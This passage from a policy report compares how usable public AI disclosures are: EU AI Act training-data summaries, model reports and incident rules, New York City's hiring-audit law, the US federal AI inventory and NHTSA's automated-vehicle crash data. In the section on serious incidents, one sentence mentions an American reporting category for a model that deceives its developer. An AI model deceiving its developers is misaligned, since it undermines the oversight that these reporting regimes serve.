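|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | PDF in the model repository | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | PDF on the project's website | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | PDF on Google Drive | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | Interactive web page | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Text file in the model repository | 33% | 25% |

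The low-scoring entries show how a template can fail. When asked whether it had trained Phi-4 on public data, Microsoft answered that it follows the relevant laws on personal information. It also left out the section on users' data. SpeakLeash referred readers to outside papers for details of its public sources. Hugging Face skipped one field about synthetic data and put the answer in the next, an error that software copying the fields into a table would not have detected. Its interactive page was also hard to save or export.

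These scores are approximate. One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores, so there were no two independent sets to compare. The researchers chose the importance weights themselves. Bria trained its model only on licensed data, so few of the detailed questions applied to it, and its high score does not mean that it disclosed more.

The paper describes each overall score as the average of the document's section scores, but the published totals do not match those averages. On usefulness, the section scores average about 70 percent for SmolLM3 and 83 percent for Bielik, which reverses their order in the table but leaves Microsoft's document last.

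The count was a baseline from before enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But the duty already applied to newer models in January, and the small projects had complied.

Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office collect the summaries through an online form and host them all on one portal. The form could reject blank answers and record the version and date, and with the portal, readers would no longer need to search company websites. In the meantime, they have built a public website with their assessments and links to the summaries they found.

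Even a perfect summary would be of limited use for checking safety claims. For data scraped from the web, the template asks for the domains that supplied the most content, not the individual pages. A reader could learn that a company had used a large public dataset, but usually not whether that dataset contained the questions in a biology test.

### Model reports under the Code of Practice

Safety testing comes under separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must assess and reduce the risks, and most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another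 way. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A company that signs that chapter agrees to send the AI Office a model report, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. In the report, the company describes the model and its behavior, explains why it thinks the model's risks are acceptable, and documents the tests and safeguards. It includes sample inputs and outputs from the tests, as well as any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office receives the text unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions.

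The company agrees to publish a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not need to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The company makes these judgements first, and the code does not provide for a public list of the reports that the AI Office has received. If a reader finds no summary, the company may have decided that one was unnecessary, or it may not have filed a report.

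European readers can often learn more from the system cards that the same companies publish for California, which cover many of the same topics. The AI Office can compare these cards with the unredacted reports, but outsiders cannot check what the companies left out.

### Serious incidents

Providers of these models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It covers more kinds of harm than the American definition, but it requires actual harm, so it has no equivalent of the American category for a model that deceives its developer without hurting anyone.

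Under the code, companies should report much more than the four items in the state laws. A company sends an initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, updates it at least every 4 weeks, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports should identify the model and give the chain of events, the cause and the response. An analyst with access to the reports could follow an incident from discovery to resolution.

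Providers report incidents involving high-risk systems to a national authority, normally within 15 days. The omnibus redirects some of these reports to the AI Office, mainly where the same company built both the system and its general-purpose model. The AI Office forwards the information to the relevant national authority. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the duty to report these incidents starts on the same postponed dates as the main high-risk rules and has a different template from the one for general-purpose models.

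The Act does not require anyone to publish either set of reports, even as anonymised yearly totals like those California promises. Some cases may become public through enforcement. Under the omnibus, when the AI Office makes an enforcement decision about a system it supervises, it must publish the company's name, the decision's main content and any penalty. As worded, this includes decisions to close a case without finding a breach. Incidents that never lead to an investigation would remain unknown to the public.

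### The confidentiality rule and access requests

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they receive. It protects trade secrets, source code, inspections and audits, legal proceedings, and public and national security. The rules on general-purpose models refer to this article, so it covers model reports and incident reports.

The wording is narrower than California's exemption for incident reports because it protects particular interests rather than a whole class of documents. For example, the date on which the AI Office received a report is very unlikely to be a trade secret. But Article 78 gives nobody outside government a right to see the unprotected parts. By contrast, under the omnibus, national authorities that enforce fundamental-rights law, such as equality bodies, can request the documents they need "in accessible language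 and machine-readable format".

Everyone else can try requesting a model report under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law. EU citizens and residents can ask for any document the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the law covers model reports. The Commission has 15 working days to reply, with a possible extension. A requester who is refused can ask it to reconsider and then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court.

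Several exceptions would probably apply. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, however strong the public interest in the document. This is a serious obstacle to getting information about tests on biological weapons or hacking. The Commission must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission has to release the rest.

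Case law on other kinds of files supports both sides. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice rejected PTC Therapeutics' challenge to the release of a clinical study report that the company had submitted to the European medicines regulator. The Court refused to presume that the whole report was confidential, so the company had to show how disclosing particular passages would harm it. A model report is similar in that a company sends test evidence about its product to a public authority. In competition cases, however, the Court has allowed the Commission to presume that investigation files are confidential, partly because competition law has its own restrictive rules on access. The omnibus creates comparable rules for the AI Office's investigations of AI systems, which would help the Commission defend a refusal.

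With a well-chosen request, someone might obtain an existing list of model reports, their dates, or a heavily redacted copy. Test results for dangerous capabilities seem much less likely to be released. The law covers only existing documents, so the Commission would not have to compile the reports into a dataset. For incidents involving high-risk systems, requesters would often have to use each Member State's freedom-of-information law, and the results could differ between countries.

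### What a researcher could study now

Until the database opens, the training summaries are the only one of these three disclosures that an outsider could analyse systematically. Blankvoort and colleagues had to make up to 1,210 judgements (242 checks on five documents), almost as many as Wan and colleagues made for thirteen companies. Someone reusing their published checks could start sooner but would still need to search for new summaries and read each one.

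Once the database is running, it should be much easier to use than the summaries or the model reports. If the Commission offered a download, a researcher could count systems by purpose or country in minutes. The model reports probably contain the most valuable safety evidence, but outsiders can study only the parts that companies choose to publish.

### Reasons for the division

The Commission has reasons for giving different readers different information. Someone rejected by hiring software can use a plain description of the system, and a copyright holder needs to know where the training data came from. A model report may describe weaknesses in safeguards that an attacker could exploit, and a company may be more candid if only the regulator will read it. The AI Office, unlike an academic, can also demand more evidence or impose a fine.

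Critics object that secrecy leaves too much to one office. The omnibus calls for the AI Office to have enough permanent staff with technical expertise, so campaigners are not alone in worrying about its capacity. Outside readers can notice problems that an office with many companies to supervise might miss, as the Midas Project tried to do with OpenAI's framework in California. Blankvoort and colleagues similarly complain that the final drafting of the training template took place behind closed doors and that they could not tell why some fields were included and others left out.

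Police and migration systems are the hardest case. Describing how border software detects forged documents might help people evade it, but the Act also keeps the product's name and the authority using it secret. Someone wrongly flagged by such a system needs to know it exists at least as much as someone rejected by a hiring system does. Publishing the name, purpose and user, with a delay for active operations, would meet much of that need.

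There is also little reason to keep basic facts about model reports secret. The AI Office could publish a table with each model's name, the date of its report and a link to any public summary. This would reveal nothing about safeguards, and readers could see whether a report had been submitted even if it wasn't published.

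## New York City's hiring audits and the federal AI inventory: scattered posting against one file

Two older American mandates have been in force long enough for outsiders to measure how usable their records are. New York City requires employers to post audits of their hiring software on their own websites. The US government requires its agencies to list their uses of AI in a common format, and a White House office combines the lists into one file that anyone can download.

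### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must tell applicants that they use it and post a summary of the audit results "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites, the same standard that California later set for safety frameworks. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

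The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can keep using a tool with a low ratio, but posting the audit gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue.

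The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. It keeps no public register of the audits.

### The search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, measured how much a job seeker could find. The researchers started with employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, then added large internship providers and companies from an earlier pilot. They removed businesses far from New York and drew a random sample of 391. In October and November 2023, after an hour of training, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking for audits and notices on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles.

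| Employers | Number | Audit found | Notice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both a bias audit and a notice. Each student had four employers to search, and the whole exercise could have taken up to 310 hours. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without finding one. Some employers put the documents in a website footer and others in a careers FAQ or a drop-down menu. Large companies also post pay audits, privacy notices and diversity reports, which are easy to confuse with bias audits. Of the documents students flagged as possible audits, 31 percent were audits, but the researchers had told students to include anything plausible.

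The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. When Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and two supplied audits that the students had not found. The sample also leans towards professional jobs because it came largely from employers of Cornell graduates.

The number of audits found depended heavily on who was looking. A month after the law took effect, the researchers' pilot had found audits from 14 employers. In September, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported that a trade publication had found results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

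### Why a missing audit proves nothing

It would be easy to read the table as showing that 95 percent of employers broke the law. The researchers reject that reading and list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, only some of which would be violations:

| Possible reason | Would it break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer does not use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
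| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but withholds it to limit its legal risk | Yes |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, but this explains only a missing notice |
| It posted the document somewhere hard to find | Perhaps, depending on what "conspicuously" means |

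An outsider cannot tell these cases apart. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning the public lacks the information to say whether an employer has broken the law. The 5 percent is not a compliance rate, because the researchers can count the employers that posted an audit but not those that were required to post one.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the definition of a covered tool. Under the city's rules, the law applies if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could rent the same software and only one would have to publish an audit. The employer decides which case it is in and doesn't have to tell anyone. Of the 26 employers that replied to the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had chosen not to use its tools for New York jobs, which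 is some evidence that the law changes behaviour even where employers publish nothing.

The published audits may also be unrepresentative. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 13 reports, mostly PDFs, containing 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took its audit down before the search began. An archived copy has ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the company may have removed the audit because it stopped using the tool. None of this proves that employers hide bad results, and hiring software might be as even-handed as the published ratios suggest, but their average is probably too favourable.

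The reports are also hard to compare. Employers that use the same vendor may pool their data, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an audit may leave out certain periods if it discloses the choice. Employers may also omit groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. They left out about a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups.

### The State Comptroller's audit

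In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials at three city agencies, read their policies, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline and rechecked the department's review of 32 companies.

The department relies mainly on complaints, but DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the test calls never reached it. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

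City staff read the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff read the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department could have used its workbook for such reviews and consulted the city's technology office, but it did neither. Nobody has fully investigated the 17 potential violations, so the true number may be lower.

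Without a register of posted audits, the department had relied on publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union for its list of companies. Every company on the list had already posted something, so the review could not catch an employer that should have posted an audit and didn't.

In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. The first claim means little, because the law produces hardly any evidence either way. The city fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, use technical experts and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It refused to study why complaints are so rare, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller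 had identified.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells such audits, say the law lets the department look for violations on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* says the department has no power under the law to investigate proactively. Both could be right if the department may read public websites but can't demand a company's internal records without a complaint.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study and a public report on how such tools affect employees. Whoever conducts the study will have to get information directly from employers, because the posted audits do not show how many of them use the software.

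### From separate lists to a common file

Federal agencies have had to list their AI uses since a December 2020 executive order, and Congress later wrote the requirement into statute. In the early years each agency posted its own list, and the lists varied in form and quality.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the lists of 23 civilian agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that 20 of them had declared about 1,200 current and planned uses and three had declared none. Five of the 20 lists were complete for every use, and the other 15 had missing or inaccurate data. Some omitted a required fact, such as a project's stage of development, and others gave a stage that was not in the official guidance, such as "exploratory". Some entries were duplicates, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies have over 1,200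 AI uses planned or in operation, watchdog finds* (2023), and two agencies had listed software they later decided was not AI. FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are 'not fully comprehensive and accurate,' GAO reports* notes that the findings echoed earlier research at Stanford University.

GAO recommended that the 15 agencies correct their lists, but it can't compel them to. GAO says ten of the 19 agencies given recommendations in its report agreed with them.

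The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the reporting rules, then combined the agencies' lists in one spreadsheet, the *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). OMB posted it on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data, so readers no longer had to visit dozens of agency websites. The same folder held the previous year's file and a data dictionary defining the fields.

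### What the 2025 inventory asks for

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out 23 general fields, though not every AI use needs all of them. Many are multiple choice, including the stage of development, the topic and whether the system uses personal information. Others are free text, such as the problem the AI should solve and the data behind the system. Some fields hold links to privacy assessments and source code where these are public.

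Nine more fields apply to deployed systems that are "high-impact", meaning that their output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with serious effects on people. They include:

- whether the agency tested the system before using it
- whether anyone independent reviewed it
- whether the agency monitors it for harm to privacy and civil rights
- whether a person affected by a decision can appeal

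Each agency must post its list as a machine-readable CSV file, a plain-text table, at a standard address on its own website. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) has a spreadsheet and a web page for 2024, and adds a CSV file for 2025. OMB then compiles the public lists into one file. Agencies had to post their lists by 28 January 2026, and the combined file came out in the spring.

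A federal agency that uses no AI must post a notice to that effect. Local Law 144 does not require this of employers. Such a requirement would eliminate the first of the seven explanations listed.

The federal inventory has large exclusions. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not file one, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. Twenty common office uses, such as summarising reports or transcribing meetings, go on a short separate list unless they are high-impact. Agencies may withhold entries that freedom-of-information law would protect, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. If only some details are sensitive, they must publish the rest.

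### What the file shows and what it lacks

The 2025 file lists 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calls this a rise of 105 percent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 percent. They differ because of the baseline. Government Executive starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, but the later total for that year was 2,133, the figure in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. The lower number is probably an early count, since the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* offers a version of the 2024 file dated 16 December 2024. Even a single file needs a version number so that people can quote the same totals.

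Even the smaller rise overstates the growth in AI use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, more than a quarter of the increase, and the agency told FedScoop that this reflected a change in its reporting rather than in its activities. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* also reports that the file includes planned projects and retired ones, which make up about 9 percent of it.

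The federal file makes some questions quick to answer. Brookings could calculate from it that 170 of the Justice Department's uses, or 54 percent, support law enforcement. Answering a similar question about New York's employers would mean repeating the students' search, and the answer would still be unreliable.

The file's worst gaps are in the entries for the riskiest systems. It labels 445 uses as high-impact, and Brookings found that more than 85 percent of those already deployed lacked some of the required information on managing risk. An agency that left a blank may still have run the test without reporting it. Some gaps may have closed since, because agencies had until April 2026 to meet the risk rules for these systems. Around that date, several added detail to their own lists, while others removed the high-impact label. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden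 administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published more about its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025.

The label depends on each agency's judgement. Under President Biden, the stricter rules covered AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome, but under President Trump they cover only AI whose output is a "principal basis" for it. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found that agencies had kept 175 in the riskier category and removed 32, including tools for sorting threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another 110 entries in the 2025 file are labelled "presumed high-impact but determined not". Friedler thinks the new wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole, because AI usually informs a person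 who then decides.

Brookings had to match the entries by agency and name because many lacked a persistent identifier. OMB gives every use an ID and forbids agencies to reuse one, but lets them delete the ID column from the public version, which saves them almost no work. Without the ID, if an agency renames a tool between years, a reader may count it as one retired system and one new one.

### What one file changes

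In both systems, the reporting organisation decides whether the stricter rules apply to it, based on how much a decision depends on the software. A system that loses its high-impact label normally stays in the federal file, so Brookings could count the 32 downgrades and name some of them. When a New York employer decides that its tool is not covered, there is no public record of that decision.

Consolidation has not filled the gaps, however. GAO found complete lists at five of 20 agencies in 2023, and more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses were missing some information in 2025. These figures don't show whether quality has improved or declined, because they measure different things and the newer rules require more. But private researchers can now find the faults too. GAO had the authority of Congress behind its review, while Brookings, a private research institute, could measure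 the missing data from a public download.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of a register, because the two mandates differ in other ways. The federal agencies are known, but nobody has a list of employers that use hiring software. Agencies answer to the White House and face no daily fine for a blank field, although they must stop using a high-impact system that fails the risk rules unless they have a waiver. The law provides for fines against employers, but a discrimination suit that relies on their own audit may be the greater danger. A company with an impact ratio of 0.7 would therefore have a reason to stay out of a New York City register even if one existed.

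*Null Compliance* recommends a common repository with a consistent format, but it puts more weight on narrowing employers' discretion. It suggests covering any software that gives applicants a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. The city could also borrow the federal notice and have each employer declare whether it uses such software and, if so, why it believes the law does or doesn't apply. Most small businesses would only have to answer "no". Employers should also keep the audits on their own websites, where job applicants are more likely to look than in a city database.

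## Crash reports from automated vehicles: an incident dataset the public can download

Incident records can be as open as the federal AI inventory. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. It posts the reports in downloadable spreadsheets that name the companies. The states that collect AI incident reports do not make them public.

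### Who reports, and which crashes

Companies report crashes under NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), the agency served the first version on 108 carmakers, software firms and other companies. They had 24 hours to report the more serious crashes.

The order covers two technologies. An automated driving system can do all the driving in certain conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive. Companies report a crash on a public road if either system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, sets these deadlines:

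| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needed a tow | 5 days | No report on this ground alone |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

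The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, and even an unverified complaint or a news story counts as notice. A company that reports late or untruthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What the spreadsheet contains

NHTSA has released the data since June 2022 and updates it monthly. Each row gives the company, the vehicle's make, model and year, the month of the crash, the type of road, what the vehicle hit, the worst alleged injury and whether police investigated. A narrative field describes the crash in prose. To protect privacy, the agency withholds the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number.

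Four codes link the rows. A report keeps its ID when the company amends it, and each amendment gets a new version number. A third code groups reports about the same incident, and a fourth identifies vehicles that have crashed more than once.

The agency also documents its own corrections. The release log in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) records that a system fault left a report by the robotaxi company Zoox out of one month's file, and that staff merged different spellings of several companies' names. Someone whose totals changed between downloads could check the log to find out why, which was often impossible with the AI safety frameworks that Zhu collected.

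### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The June 2025 amendment extended the reporting deadline from one day to five and introduced the $1,000 threshold. Several companies generally no longer have to report the same crash, and companies with nothing to report no longer have to file a monthly notice saying so. NHTSA also cut fields from the form. Older data are now in a separate archive with different columns, so a researcher studying crashes from before and after the change has to join two sets of files. A fall in reported minor crashes after June 2025 could reflect the new threshold.

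NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order in its current form. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it sought approval to collect the reports for three more years and said it planned to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It rejected requests to add fleet mileage, near misses and independent verification.

The notice also estimates that each report takes about two hours of staff time, with one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. The 106 companies named in the order, plus a few expected newcomers, would spend a total of 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous approval.

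### What researchers learned from the file

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, used the data to compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed about a quarter because the crash was not on a public road, a human was driving, or they did not consider the event a crash.

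Companies had been reporting scratches, while more than half of all US crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police. To account for this difference, the three researchers read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. Only 22 percent of the crashes met this standard, even counting the "maybes".

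Teoh and colleagues calculated Waymo's crash rates by dividing its driverless crashes by the mileage the company publishes voluntarily. For human drivers, they divided police-reported crashes by federal traffic estimates for the same urban areas, leaving out motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower overall and 91 percent lower for rear-ending another vehicle.

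The results behind this average vary widely by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin. IIHS advised treating the Austin figure with caution. The study is a preprint and relies partly on the researchers' reading of the companies' own accounts.

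Waymo's own researchers had already published a peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million driverless miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They took Waymo's crashes from the same federal file, sorted them into eleven types and compared them with police data for similar vehicles, roads and places. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. An earlier Waymo study of 7.1 million miles had found an 80 percent lower rate of crashes with any reported injury and a 55 percent lower rate of police-reported crashes.

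Waymo has an interest in such results. Because the crash reports are public, IIHS could check the claim without asking the company for its incident records, and it reached a similar conclusion. It could not check the mileage in the same way, so both analyses rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint that lists no institution, compares the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have, which doesn't require mileage data. Jang used a language model to sort each crash narrative into a standard type, then compared the mix for 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large.

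The model's crash classifications matched the file's structured fields only 74 percent of the time. Jang checked whether the model's mistakes could explain the results and found that correcting them would strengthen the finding on single-vehicle crashes. The finding on turning crashes is less secure because the file has no field to check that category against. The method can include every company that files reports, though Waymo accounts for 79 percent of the driverless crashes in the sample. It can't show which company crashes most often.

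Jang's work also helps interpret the IIHS study's finding, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower than that of human drivers. Driverless cars often travel with nobody inside to be hurt. Among the 167 driverless crashes Jang examined, 44 percent of those with a passenger involved an injury, compared with 14 percent of those without one. Empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes involved an injury. Anyone can make this correction, because the form asks whether all passengers wore seat belts and offers "no passenger in vehicle" as an answer.

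### The missing mileage

The order does not require companies to report how far their fleets drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that they also don't have to disclose whether a human driver was present during those miles. Omitting that information can reverse a ranking of companies even when their total mileage is public.

Suppose two companies each report 20 crashes in a year, all without a driver on board:

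| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 20 | 20 |
| All automated miles | 10 million | 8 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Driverless miles only | 4 million | 5 million |
| Crashes per million driverless miles | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Company B had fewer crashes per driverless mile than Company A, the right comparison because all 20 crashes happened without a driver. Dividing by all of Company A's miles makes it look safer, but most of those miles had a safety driver who might have prevented a crash. If A's press office had published only its total mileage, nobody outside the company could have corrected the mistake.

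In a letter to NHTSA, the institute asked the agency to require monthly mileage for each fleet by location (IIHS, 2026). NHTSA replied that the order is an early-warning system for defects and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation. This fairly describes what the regulator needs, because a single report of a car driving through a red light can justify an inquiry, but the public cannot require companies to disclose their mileage. Companies presumably track this mileage already, so reporting a monthly total should add little to the two hours they spend on each report.

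Waymo updates its public page of crash rates when the federal government releases new crash data. Other operators publish little or no mileage, so the most closely studied company is one that chose to publish its data, and its results don't show how safe the others are.

### Duplicates and inconsistent codes

A reporter who counted the rows in the files would greatly overstate the number of crashes. Jang reduced the filings on automated driving systems in this order:

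| Records kept | Number |
|---|---|
| All filings, 2021–2026 | 3,773 |
| Latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| Automated system confirmed as on | 3,253 |
| Public roads only | 3,031 |
| One row per incident | 2,668 |

Many of the duplicates arose because two companies reported the same crash. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both reported Cruise's crashes, while Waymo and Transdev, the contractor that supplied its test drivers, both reported some of Waymo's. The incident code identified nearly all of these duplicates, and Jang found only five pairs that it did not link. IIHS is less satisfied with the codes and wants NHTSA to ensure that they are never missing and stay the same between releases. It considers data good if a researcher can download the latest file, run a program and get usable results, which it considers impossible at present.

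Companies also interpret the same form differently. For cars with no driver, Waymo answered "none" to the question about who was operating the car, while Cruise answered "remote" because staff elsewhere could assist its cars. A search for "none" in the 2021–2024 data returns 456 results, 455 of which are Waymo crashes. Adding "remote" returns 120 more, but some of these may involve cars that a person was steering from a distance. IIHS has asked NHTSA to separate remote driving from remote advice, but the form does not do so.

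The tow field is misleading for a different reason. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and in 159 only the other vehicle did. Another car had usually hit the automated vehicle while it was stationary, so damage alone should have led to more tows of the other vehicle. Jang attributes the difference to companies collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. If a tow is treated as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes seem ten times more common among driverless cars than among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the serious group.

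### Redacted and incomplete narratives

Companies can claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. For the narrative, they must bracket the words they want withheld and send NHTSA a request explaining why. The agency keeps those words out of the public file until its chief counsel rules on the request.

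Consumer Reports (2026), in comments to NHTSA, argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. IIHS wants the agency to stop companies from withholding whole narratives, and asks why some remove road names that other crash databases include. Neither compares companies by how much they redact. Readers can easily do this by filtering the file by company and counting the redactions, since each one leaves a standard phrase in the cell.

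Fully redacted narratives seem to be rare in crash reports on automated driving systems. Teoh and colleagues dropped only two incidents because the narrative was incomplete, and Jang found 15 of 2,668 narratives too short to use. Partial redactions could still remove important details, and neither study covers the separate file on driver assistance.

The unredacted narratives have gaps too. In at least 18 percent of the crashes where a structured field recorded an airbag deployment, the narrative did not mention it. The companies' wording can also influence readers. In 26 crashes, the damage-location fields showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle, but the language model identified this from the narrative in only seven.

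### Crashes that the company does not hear about

A robotaxi records its surroundings in detail and sends data to its operator, but a privately owned car with driver assistance may send its manufacturer nothing. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a company with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone. When NHTSA released the first data, it said they could not be used to compare manufacturers' safety.

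Consumer Reports gives two examples from a federal investigation of BlueCruise. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when investigators contacted the company. Ford collected data from its cars, but had not designed its data collection system to transmit information about crashes.

Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles to be required to look for crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, noting that it covers information from any source. This only partly answers the objection, because a company can comply without looking. AI developers would have the same incentive not to look if their duty to report began only when they discovered an incident.

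### California's separate reports

Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report any collision that causes injury or any amount of property damage. These reports cover only one state but go back seven years further than the federal data. Jang describes a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that combined both sources, matching 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar conditions. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but their crashes were 5.25 times as frequent as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent while turning.

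The turning result appears to conflict with Jang's, but Abdel-Aty and Ding included vehicles with driver assistance and estimated the odds of a crash, while Jang looked only at driverless cars and the mix of crash types. Findings from the same public records can therefore look contradictory until a reader checks what each study covers.

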